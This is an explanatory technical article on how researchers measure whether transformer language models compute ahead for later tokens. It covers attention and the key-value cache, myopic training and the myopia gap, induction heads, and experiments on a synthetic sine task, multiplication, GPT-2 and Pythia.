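# How to measure whether a language model computes in advance for later tokens

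## How computation at one position reaches later predictions

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The model keeps much of what it computed in each run and uses it in every later run. Researchers want to know how much of this stored computation helps predict later tokens, and whether training shaped it for that purpose or it is a by-product of predicting the next token. These questions are the measurable part of a looser question, whether language models plan ahead.

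### One short text, layer by layer

If each word and the full stop is one token, the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" has nine positions. A position is the place of one token together with all the computation the model does there.

The model first gives each token a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each position alone. Both parts add their output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Because layers add to the vector, what an early layer contributes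 stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at "sat" into probabilities for the token after "sat".

Elhage and colleagues found that the directions that encode the current token and the next-token prediction mostly take up a small fraction of that vector's dimensions. Layers can use the rest to store other information, including information that has little to do with the current token.

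Attention is where positions meet. It is the only operation that makes one token's vector depend on another's, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. At position $i$ the model multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query is a search pattern, the key is a label for queries to match, and the value is the content that a match delivers. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of values:

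$$\text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The sums stop at $i$, which makes the model causal: "sat" can draw on "The" and "cat" but never on "mat". Each layer runs several of these operations side by side, with different matrices, and each one is an attention head.

Adding a tenth token changes nothing at the first nine positions, so the software stores their keys and values at every layer in a key-value cache and reuses them. These keys and values are the only internal route by which computation at one position can affect a later one. *InferScale* (2026), a paper on serving models efficiently, bases its formal analysis on this property.

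Information moves from lower layers to higher ones as well as from earlier positions to later ones. Keys and values at layer 21 come from the hidden state after layer 20, so later positions can use the output of layer 20 at "sat" only from layer 21 upward. The final layer's output at "sat" never enters the cache. Any preparation for later tokens therefore has to happen early enough in the stack to leave some layers that can use it.

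Computation at one position can also affect later predictions by an external route, through the emitted token. That token becomes input and affects everything after it, regardless of what happened inside the model. An experiment that disturbs a hidden state may change the emitted token, and then the later text will differ because the input has changed. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how a language model picks among equally valid numbers, reports a case where an edit affected the next prediction without changing the emitted token. The experimenters edited the feed-forward output of layer 29 at the position just before the answer. The model still emitted the digit 1, but the edit had altered the keys and values in layers 30 to 35. They then exchanged cached states between edited and unedited runs. Swapping the values alone reproduced about 54% of the edit's effect on the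 next prediction, and swapping the keys alone about 14%. The effect was on probabilities, which can shift without changing the text. On one held-out prompt, every continuation they tried still came out as 17.

### Why next-token training reaches backwards

Training a transformer only on next-token prediction can still reward computation that helps predict later tokens, because gradients from the loss at later positions flow back through attention to the computation at earlier positions.

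During training, the whole text is available, so the model predicts the next token at every position in one pass. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the sum of these losses over all positions. To do this, it works backwards through every computation that contributed to the sum and calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the sum. The loss at the second "cat" depends on attention to earlier positions, and therefore on the keys and values at "sat" and the computation that produced them. So part of the training signal for the computation at "sat" comes from a prediction six tokens later.

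Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by pretending that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient of the total is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The first sum holds each position's effect on its own loss. The second holds its effect on later losses. Put the terms in a grid, with one row for each position that computes and one column for each position that incurs a loss, and the second kind all lie off the diagonal, which is why Wu and colleagues call them the off-diagonal terms. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, make the same split and label the two parts "prediction" and "state". In a real model every position uses the same weights, so the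 two parts arrive added together. (The sharing has a side effect: a feature can turn up at a position where it is useless because the weights learned it at another where it helps.)

The off-diagonal terms make preparation possible, but whether they produce much of it is an empirical question. Wu and colleagues named two explanations for why earlier positions contain information useful at later ones.

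*Pre-caching* means computing a feature at one position because it lowers the loss at later positions, even if it doesn't improve the prediction at the current position. It is like soaking beans tonight for tomorrow's dinner.

*Breadcrumbs* are features that the model computes to predict the next token and that also happen to help with later predictions. Their later usefulness plays no part in why the model computes them.

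Wu and colleagues rightly put "deliberately" in quotation marks when they define pre-caching, because the distinction depends on which losses shaped the computation and doesn't imply that the model intends anything. To test for pre-caching, they train a second model without the off-diagonal gradient terms and measure how much worse it predicts, a difference they call the myopia gap. The two explanations can both hold at once. If a single feature helps with both current and later predictions, both parts of the gradient push towards it.

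### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Does the model think ahead?" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different kind of experiment.

| Question | Method that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Presence: does a hidden state contain information about a later token? | Look-ahead probes: small models that learn to predict a token several steps ahead from one hidden state |
| Use: does the model rely on that information when it gets there? | Interventions: activation patching (swapping in a hidden state from another run), steering (adding a vector), feature circuits, attention knockout (cutting chosen positions off from earlier ones) |
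| Cause: did later losses lead the model to compute it? | Myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal gradient, and tracing a feature's growth back to particular losses |
| Cost: does computing it make the present prediction worse? | The local myopia bonus: how far present predictions could improve if the stored past stayed fixed and the model ignored the future |

In practice, presence and use do not always coincide, and the best-documented case is information that is present but not used. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied rhyming couplets in three families of open models. Probes found information about the coming rhyme in the hidden state at the line break in many of the models. But when the experimenters patched that state, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on it while writing the second line; the others kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. Judged by probes alone,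 many more models would have seemed to plan. Even for Gemma, the paper leaves open whether the model uses the state at the line break when it runs normally, or whether that state has influence only when a patch inserts it.

In the breadcrumbs explanation, a later position uses a feature that didn't form to help the later prediction. Suppose a feature at "sat" formed purely to predict "on", and a later position came to depend on it. Damaging the feature would then damage the later prediction, so a patching experiment would give a clear positive result. The result would be the same if the feature had formed for the later prediction. Interventions on a finished model therefore show how the model uses a feature, but they provide little evidence about which losses caused it to form.

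A position can also affect later predictions without encoding a guess at a future word. It may hold an intermediate result, or a label that makes the position easier to find. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports evidence consistent with this. In Gemma 2, features that mostly affected later predictions contributed less to a look-ahead probe than features that affected the next token.

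The question with the least direct evidence is whether preparing for later tokens interferes with predicting the next one. The hidden state may have enough spare dimensions for both, or preparation may take up capacity that the next-token prediction needs. Monea and colleagues studied this by changing the architecture. They inserted an extra slot after every input token, took the next-token prediction from that slot, and let later positions read its keys and values only within a short window. The input tokens' own slots then carried the long-term state. At 1.678 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, this design had a loss of 2.390 on held-out text, compared with 2.458 for a standard transformer.

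An extra slot also means extra computation, so they trained a control with the same slots in which a single slot both made the prediction and carried the long-term state. It reached 2.410. By that comparison, most of the improvement comes from the extra computation, and about 0.02 comes from separating the two jobs. That remainder was 0.019 to 0.021 at all five model sizes, which suggests that predicting now and storing for later do compete, but modestly. The main results come from single training runs, though a check with three random seeds on a smaller model also favoured separation. The comparison concerns what an architecture can learn, and it doesn't measure how much a given trained model gives up at a given token.

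### Induction heads: a record that later positions read

At least one mechanism for storing information at one position and reading it at a later one is well understood. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. After "A B … A", it raises the probability of "B", so given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in two-layer transformers without MLPs, and it takes two attention heads in different layers.

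In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 3 attends one step back and adds to the hidden state at "sat" the information that the previous token was "cat". The second layer computes its key for "sat" from that hidden state, so the key also carries this information. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches keys that mark "cat" as the previous token, so the head attends to "sat". It reads the value there and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

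One layer cannot do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the first "sat" and the second "cat" initially have nothing in common. An earlier layer therefore has to write the link between them before a later layer can search for it. The later layer then moves only the word "sat". The useful preparation is in the key, which records that "cat" came before "sat". This is a fact about the past and not a prediction, so a probe for future tokens at position 3 would have no reason to find it.

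Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The heads still found and copied the right continuations. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) extended the work to 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 experiments that disabled individual heads. Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced how much those models benefited from a longer context. For large models with MLPs, they had only correlational evidence that these heads account for most of that benefit. According to a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

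Induction heads show that, at least in small models, later positions read a record written at an earlier one. They don't show whether models learn to write that record because it helps later predictions. Rofin and colleagues built a toy task that needs a similar two-layer circuit. The first half of each sequence is random, so a record of the preceding token doesn't help predict the next one there. Models trained without the gradient from later losses failed to learn the task. The cause is harder to identify in ordinary text, because knowing that "cat" came before "sat" also helps predict what comes right after "sat", and a previous-token head could form for that reason alone.

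## Myopic training: blocking the gradient from later losses

Myopic training separates the two possible causes of a previous-token head by removing one of them, the influence of later losses, and training again. If the resulting model predicts about as well as an ordinary one, a model of that kind can predict that well without preparing for later tokens.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) describes informal trials at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with four ordinary transformers and four whose attention layers blocked the gradients from later losses. Blocking reduced performance only a little in the smallest models and more in the larger ones, but janus published no figures and warned readers not to treat the trials as strong evidence. Wu and colleagues later turned the idea into a precisely defined measurement.

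### Which parts of the gradient remain

With a separate copy $\theta_i$ of the weights for each position, as before, the gradient of the total loss is a sum over pairs:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

With three positions there are six terms, and they form a triangle:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at 1 | $\boldsymbol{\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1}$ (kept) | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ |
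| Computation at 2 | | $\boldsymbol{\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2}$ (kept) | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ |
| Computation at 3 | | | $\boldsymbol{\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3}$ (kept) |

The cells at the lower left are empty because a later position cannot affect an earlier prediction. Myopic training keeps the three terms on the diagonal and drops the other three. For sequences of 64 tokens, the length Wu and colleagues used for text, it keeps only 64 of 2,080 terms. Even so, in Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the rest throughout training.

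The term at the top right covers every route from position 1 to the loss at position 3. Position 3 may attend to position 1 directly, or to position 2, which attended to position 1 in a lower layer. Myopic training blocks the gradient wherever one position attends to another, so it blocks both routes.

The triangle has no terms for the external route through the emitted token, because during training on a fixed text the next input is the text's actual next token, whatever the model predicted. As janus points out, even ordinary training therefore gives a model no incentive to make predictions that would steer the text towards something easier to predict.

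Myopic training does not change the forward computation. Position 3 still attends to positions 1 and 2 and still learns to use their information better, but positions 1 and 2 get no training signal for being useful to position 3. Monea and colleagues used separate slots to measure the harm from mixing the two kinds of signal, whereas myopic training measures how much the off-diagonal signal contributes.

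### An example with two numbers

A made-up model with two positions is enough to show the definitions at work. The first position has one adjustable number, $a$, and the second has one, $b$. The losses are

$$\ell_1=a^2,\qquad \ell_2=(a+b-3)^2+b^2 .$$

The first loss is lowest at $a=0$. The second is low when $a+b$ is close to 3 and $b$ is small, so a larger $a$ would reduce it.

Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives $a=b=1$. In myopic training, only the gradient of $\ell_1$ updates $a$, so $a$ goes to 0. The second loss is then lowest at $b=1.5$.

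| | Ordinary ($a=b=1$) | Myopic ($a=0$, $b=1.5$) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at position 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss at position 2 | 2 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| Total | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The myopia gap is 1.5, the difference between an improvement of 1 now and a worsening of 2.5 later. Wu and colleagues call the improvement the myopia bonus and the worsening the myopia malus.

In general, when every position has its own weights (the "untied" case), a model is myopic if its weights $\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_n$ satisfy

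$$\tilde\theta_i\in\arg\min_{\theta_i}\ \ell_i(\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_{i-1},\theta_i)\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

So each position minimises its own loss, treating the earlier positions as fixed. More than one set of weights may satisfy this condition, so the myopia gap uses the myopic model with the lowest total loss. The gap is that loss minus the lowest total loss of any model. It cannot be negative, because the myopic models are a subset of all models.

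The split into bonus and cost extends to any number of positions. Start from the best ordinary model, make position 1 myopic, and readjust all the later positions to do as well as they jointly can. Then do the same for position 2, and so on to the end. If $B_i$ is what position $i$ gains when it becomes myopic and $M_i$ is what the positions after it lose, then

$$\text{myopia gap}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i-B_i),\qquad M_i\ge B_i\ge 0 .$$

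(Wu and colleagues give the bonus a negative sign in this formula. Here it is positive, to match their definition of the local bonus below.)

If the first loss is instead $(a-3)^2$ and the second is unchanged, the first position's own loss is lowest at $a=3$, which is also the most useful value for the second position. With $a=3$ and $b=0$, both losses are zero, so ordinary and myopic training end at the same values and the gap is 0. This is the breadcrumbs case, because the second prediction depends heavily on $a$, but $a$ would have the same value if the later loss had never affected it.

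### Shared weights

A real transformer uses the same weights at every position, and the definition above doesn't carry over directly. Choosing one $\theta$ to minimise $\ell_i(\theta,\dots,\theta)$ would adjust the past along with the present, and so would bring pre-caching back in. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past copies fixed and vary only the present one. Shared ("tied") weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

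$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

The weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if no other weights would make better present predictions, summed over all positions, from the stored past that $\tilde\theta$ produces, with that past held fixed.

Sharing weights between positions changes the outcome of the first example. With $a=b=\theta$, ordinary training still reaches $\theta=1$ and a total loss of 3, but myopic training now reaches $\theta=0.75$ and a total loss of 3.375. The gap between the two totals therefore falls from 1.5 to 0.375. The first position's own loss is lowest at 0, and no gradient from a later loss reaches that position. It still ends up with 0.75 because both positions use the same weight, and the second position's own loss raises that weight.

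This side effect of sharing weights across positions is called circuit sharing, and Rofin and colleagues point out that myopic training doesn't remove it. The only features myopic training can't learn are those that don't help predict the next token at any position, because it has no signal for learning them. So in a real transformer, some of what looks like preparation can survive in the myopic model, and the gap doesn't include it.

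The gap compares two models. For a single trained model with weights $\theta^*$, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus:

$$\hat c(\theta^*)=\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\Big).$$

Only the present weights vary, while the stored past stays fixed. In the shared-weights example, the ordinary solution has $\theta^*=1$ and a total loss of 3. With the stored value held at 1, the best present value is $\theta=2/3$, which lowers the total loss to about 2.67. The local myopia bonus is therefore about 0.33. It is a substitute for the bonus in the split of the gap. Computing that bonus would take a separate optimisation for each position, and for a language model each optimisation would be a full training run.

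### When the procedure reaches a myopic model

The definitions describe where training should end up, and whether myopic training gets there is a separate matter. Write $f(\tilde\theta,\theta)=\sum_i\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$, with $\tilde\theta$ for the past copies and $\theta$ for the present one. Each step of myopic training is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\tilde\theta,\theta)\Big|_{\tilde\theta=\theta=\theta^{(t)}},$$

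where $\eta$ is the step size. The step takes the slope with respect to the present copy only, but then it updates all the copies, because they are the same weights. Wu and colleagues prove that for some step size this converges to a myopic solution if $f$ meets three conditions.

*Strong convexity* means that the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has a single lowest point and no flat floor.

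*Smoothness* means that the slope never changes too abruptly, so that a small enough step has a predictable effect.

*Forward bias* is the condition specific to this method. Changing the weights changes the gradient in two ways, through the present computation and through the stored past. Forward bias requires that the two effects together push the weights back towards the solution in every direction, and that the push is not vastly stronger in some directions than in others. Formally, $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}f+\nabla^2_{\tilde\theta\theta}f$ must be positive definite with a bounded condition number wherever $\tilde\theta=\theta$. Under these conditions, each training step brings any two sets of weights closer together, so training converges to the same weights from any starting point.

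The shared-weights example meets all three. The present contributes 6 to the sum and the past contributes 2, and myopic training follows the slope $8\theta-6$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.744, and converges to 0.75.

Without forward bias, myopic training can diverge. This happens if the second position reads the first number multiplied by −4, so that $\ell_2=(-4a+b-3)^2+b^2$. The loss is still a smooth bowl, and a myopic solution still exists at $\theta=-3$. But the slope is now $-2\theta-6$, where the coefficient of $\theta$ is the sum of 6 from the present and −8 from the past. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 0.6, 1.32, 2.18 and keeps growing without limit. Each step lowers the loss with the past held fixed, but it also changes the past, which moves the slope away from zero by more than the step moved it toward zero.

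With separate weights at each position, the proof doesn't need forward bias. The first position's weights converge first, because its loss doesn't depend on the weights at any other position. The second position's weights can then adjust to a first position that has stopped changing, and the same argument applies to each later position in turn.

Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers, because the past affects a prediction only through attention, while the present also affects it through the feed-forward layers. The theorem also assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights, which is not true of real neural networks. Training such a network can end at many different weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that myopic training finds the best myopic model, or even any myopic model. Experimenters measure the difference between a myopic training run and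 an ordinary one, so the measured gap will be too large if the myopic run ends further from its own optimum than the ordinary run does.

### Blocking the gradient inside attention

Only the attention code has to change. At every layer, the program copies the hidden states of the earlier positions and detaches the copies, which means that it treats them as constants when it computes gradients. It then multiplies the copies by the key and value matrices to get substitute keys $\tilde k_j$ and values $\tilde v_j$. The current position keeps its ordinary key and value. The output at position $i$ is

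$$\text{out}_i=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}\,v_i+\sum_{j<i}e^{q_i\cdot \tilde k_j/\sqrt d}\,\tilde v_j}{e^{q_i\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}+\sum_{j<i}e^{q_i\cdot \tilde k_j/\sqrt d}} .$$

The copies hold the same numbers as the originals, so this output is identical to that of ordinary attention. Only the gradient differs.

In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model predicts "sat" at position 9, after the second "cat". The loss there can adjust the query at position 9 and the key and value matrices applied to the hidden state at position 3. The gradient stops at that hidden state, so this loss doesn't train the lower layers at position 3, where a previous-token head would record that "cat" came before. Losses at later positions can therefore train the model to look for such a record but not to write one.

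Wu and colleagues thus count the key and value matrices as part of the position that reads. Rofin and colleagues instead stop the gradient after the model has computed the keys and values, which also keeps those matrices from learning from how later positions read the keys and values. Their version withholds more of the training signal, so gaps measured with the two versions are not directly comparable.

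Training would be very slow if the program had to handle positions one by one. Wu and colleagues avoid this by computing attention for all positions with the substitutes and then putting the real entries back on the diagonal:

$$\tilde Y=A\tilde V+\operatorname{diag}(A)\,(V-\tilde V).$$

Here $V$ and $\tilde V$ hold the real and substitute values, one row per position. $A$ holds the attention weights, with real keys on the diagonal and substitute keys elsewhere, and $\operatorname{diag}(A)$ keeps only its diagonal. (Anyone reimplementing this should use the matrix form, because the paper's token-by-token derivation has a sign error in its last line.)

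The same code produces two other models, depending on what it substitutes for the past.

| Substitute for past keys and values | Resulting model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from detached copies of the model's own hidden states | Myopic model | Myopia gap |
| Taken from a separate, frozen ordinary model | Local myopic model | Local myopia bonus of the frozen model |
| Zeros | "Transformer bigram" | Baseline with no access to the past |

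The local myopic model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token from a past that another model supplies during both training and evaluation. Later positions never read the local myopic model's computation, so all of it can go towards predicting the next token. Its advantage over the frozen model is an estimate of the local myopia bonus. The bonus is defined using the best possible weights, which training generally won't find, so the true bonus is probably somewhat larger than the estimate.

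A bigram model predicts each token only from the one before it. The transformer bigram does roughly the same with a full-sized network. Past positions still take up a share of its attention, since a key of zero gives a weight of $e^0=1$ before normalisation, but they add nothing to the attention output. The difference between its loss and the ordinary model's shows how much access to past positions lowers the loss, and the myopia gap can be judged against that difference. A gap of 0.1 would be large if losing the past entirely raised the loss by 0.2, and small if it raised the loss by 2.

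### What a small gap leaves open

The myopia gap depends on both the architecture and the data. A small gap means that some myopic model predicts nearly as well as the best ordinary one, but as Wu and colleagues note, we can infer little from it about how any particular ordinary model works.

Suppose the first position has room for only one of two features. With the first feature, the loss is 0 now and 4.6 later. With the second, it is 2 now and 2.5 later. Ordinary training picks the second feature because its total loss is 4.5, compared with 4.6 for the first. The gap is only 0.1 because the increase of 2 in the present loss nearly cancels the decrease of 2.1 in the later loss. The local myopia bonus would be 2, so it would reveal this trade-off.

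The local myopia bonus misses a different case, in which preparing for later tokens doesn't worsen the current prediction. Suppose the first position has two numbers, $a$ and $c$, with losses $\ell_1=a^2$ and $\ell_2=(c-3)^2$. Ordinary training sets $c$ to 3 only because that lowers the later loss, so this is clearly pre-caching. But $c$ doesn't affect the first loss, so the local myopia bonus is 0.

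The formal gap is also 0 here. Every value of $c$ is equally good for the first position, so a model with $c=3$ satisfies the definition of a myopic model. But myopic training wouldn't find that model, because no gradient reaches $c$. If $c$ starts at 0, it stays there, and the later loss is 9. Strong convexity excludes this case by ruling out flat directions, but a large network may well have many of them. The measured gap would therefore detect this preparation, although the formal gap does not.

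How often a model gives up accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones depends on how limited its capacity is. janus claims that ordinary training will lead models to make this trade-off, especially when the next token is easy. In the comments, David Krueger asked whether that would hold with unlimited capacity, and Caspar Oesterheld answered that it would not. Oesterheld illustrated the trade-off with a small model in which a shared function interprets the input and passes the result to two predictors, one for the first item and one for the second. Both losses train the shared function, so if it is small it has to compromise between them. Only the first loss trains the first predictor, so that predictor is already myopic. In an ordinary transformer, the final layer's feed-forward computation at "sat" is myopic too, because it never enters the cache and so no later loss can shape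 it.

The gap can also be small when a model computes a good deal about the future. To predict the next move in a chess game, a model may have to work out how the opponent would reply several moves on. That work lowers the loss on the next token, so myopic training doesn't remove it. A probe might then find later moves in the hidden states of a myopic model, even though the losses on later tokens could not have caused this.

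## What myopic training found in synthetic tasks, arithmetic and text

Chess is an ambiguous case because looking ahead also helps with the next move. To get a clear case of pre-caching, Wu and colleagues built a task in which one particular value never helps with the current prediction. They then tried multiplication and ordinary text, where nobody knew beforehand how much preparation would help.

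### A value that only later positions need

Each sequence in the synthetic task has 64 positions. Position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$, drawn from a bell curve around zero, and a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model must output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

When the switch is off, the answer is the number the position has just received. When it is on, the answer is the sum of ten sines, one for each of the ten preceding numbers. Neither answer involves $\sin(10x_n)$, so computing it at position $n$ doesn't help with the answer there. But it is part of the answer at any of the next ten positions where the switch is on.

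A two-layer transformer could solve this in two ways. With pre-caching, each position computes the sine of its own number in layer 1, and attention in layer 2 adds the ten sines. With brute force, layer 1 contributes nothing, attention in layer 2 fetches the ten raw numbers, and one feed-forward step computes the sum of their sines. Brute force is much harder for a network of the same size, because a single layer has to compute a function of ten variables instead of a function of one.

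Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on 30 million sequences for each of four values of $p$, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. They measured the error with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. They divided this loss by $p$ because only a fraction $p$ of positions needs the sum.

| $p$ | Chance that none of the next ten positions needs the sine | Ordinary loss | Myopic loss |
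|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so at $p=1$ the myopic model had learned nothing useful. It did slightly better at the other settings. The ordinary model came close to the right answer even at $p=0.01$, where nine out of ten stored sines go unused.

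A low loss doesn't show how the model gets its answers, so Wu and colleagues also fitted linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state. Before layer 1, the hidden state at position $n$ correlated only with $x_n$. After layer 1, it contained the sine of $x_n$ but none of the earlier sines. After layer 2, it also contained the ten earlier sines, which all lay along a single direction, as they would if the model kept only their sum. These steps match the pre-caching method. In the myopic model, the correlations looked more like those of a crude brute-force method.

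If a linear probe recovers $\sin(10x_n)$, the model must have computed it. The probe cannot compute a sine itself, and the linear correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is below $10^{-20}$. This matters because a probe that does the computation itself can mislead the experimenter about what the model computes.

This is the clearest evidence that next-token training can produce pre-caching. Wu and colleagues also infer that a transformer cannot do well on the task without it, but that may hold only for networks this small. A sum of ten sines splits into ten functions of one variable, so a feed-forward layer about ten times as wide as one sine requires could compute it, provided attention delivered the ten numbers separately. A much larger myopic model might therefore succeed by computing all ten sines at once.

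### Multiplication and padding zeros

For multiplication, Wu and colleagues trained a model from random weights, using the architecture of GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each digit is a separate token, the least significant digit comes first, and zeros pad the numbers to a fixed length. With padding to four digits, for example, 12 × 34 = 408 becomes 2100 × 4300 = 80400000.

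The model could start computing the product while it is still reading the second number. That work doesn't help it predict the next digit of the input, which is random, but it could later help it predict the digits of the answer.

The models trained on 10 million examples with numbers of up to eight digits. The test used 1,024 new problems for each combination of lengths, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. When either number had three digits or fewer, both kinds of model were almost always right. Differences appeared on harder problems:

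| Digits in first × second number | Ordinary accuracy | Myopic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 × 8 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 6 × 5 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 7 × 4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 8 × 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gap between the ordinary and myopic models is widest at intermediate difficulty, since neither model can do the hardest problems. Putting the eight-digit number first instead of second halves the ordinary model's accuracy and shrinks the gap from 0.73 to 0.10.

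Wu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the padding. At a padding zero, the next token is usually another zero, so predicting it takes little computation and the model could use that position to work on the product. They trained new models on numbers of at most five digits, padded either to five digits or to ten. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved and solved about 99% of the five-digit by five-digit problems. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% on those problems, and from 98% to 43% on four-digit by four-digit ones.

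The contrast fits the idea that ordinary training teaches the model to do useful computation at the padding positions. The evidence is indirect, though, because accuracy doesn't show what a model computes at a zero, and this experiment didn't use probes as the sine task did. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model declined because the relevant digits are harder for attention to locate in a longer input, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the ordinary model presumably faced the same difficulty but gained more from the extra positions than it lost.

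Later work gives a better idea of what a model might store. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer transformer that failed completely at multiplication under standard training but reached 99% accuracy after researchers made one change. The successful model's attention patterns showed that it cached partial products and retrieved them later. Standard training includes the gradient from later losses, so the initial failure shows that this gradient doesn't guarantee a model will learn to store what it needs.

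### GPT-2 on ordinary text

The arithmetic results don't show how much preparation matters in ordinary text. To measure that, Wu and colleagues trained models with the same GPT-2 architecture from random weights on MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset built from web searches. Each model made one pass over 4.6 million sequences of at most 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss on held-out text | Difference from ordinary |
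|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | |
| Myopic | 3.40 | +0.12 |
| Local myopic (reads the ordinary model's stored past) | 3.26 | −0.02 |
| Transformer bigram (no access to the past) | 5.33 | +2.05 |

The measured myopia gap is 0.12. Removing all access to earlier tokens raises the loss by 2.05, so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of that access. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the breadcrumbs explanation.

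The 94% overstates the case for breadcrumbs. Much of the benefit of context comes from knowing which words have already occurred, and a later position can get that from the earlier tokens' initial vectors, which exist before any layer runs and are neither breadcrumbs nor pre-caching. A fairer baseline would let later positions read only those initial vectors. The difference between that model and the ordinary one would measure how much computed features contribute, and 0.12 might be a considerable share of that difference.

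The 0.12 difference in loss is not negligible, since it means the myopic model gives the correct next token about 11% less probability on geometric average. For comparison, the extra slots that Monea and colleagues added to a transformer lowered its loss by 0.068 in total, though with larger models and different text.

The local myopic model could use all of its computation for the next token, yet it predicted only slightly better than the ordinary model, with a local myopia bonus of 0.02. So the ordinary model seems to lose little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones.

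Averages over a whole sequence conceal a pattern. Wu and colleagues compared losses position by position on a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books, moving a window along the text to reduce noise. At the start of the window the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one. There is little past to read there, and the myopic model spends nothing on the future. As the past grew longer, it quickly fell behind. Overall its loss was 4.77, against 4.67 for the ordinary model. (Both losses are higher than before because neither model had trained on books.)

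Pre-caching predicts this pattern, in which myopic training lowers the loss slightly at early positions and raises it by more at later ones. The average gap therefore depends on the length of the window. A longer window has a smaller share of early positions, so its average gap could well be larger than 0.12, but these runs don't extend beyond 64 tokens.

### Does the gap grow with model size?

To test whether GPT-2 small's size explained the small gap, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models from the Pythia suite, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap in loss widened with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

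Unlike the GPT-2 runs, the Pythia runs started from published checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training. Wu and colleagues had 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, too few to train the larger models from scratch, so they trained each checkpoint further, both ordinarily and myopically. The myopic runs therefore began with whatever features losses at later tokens had already shaped.

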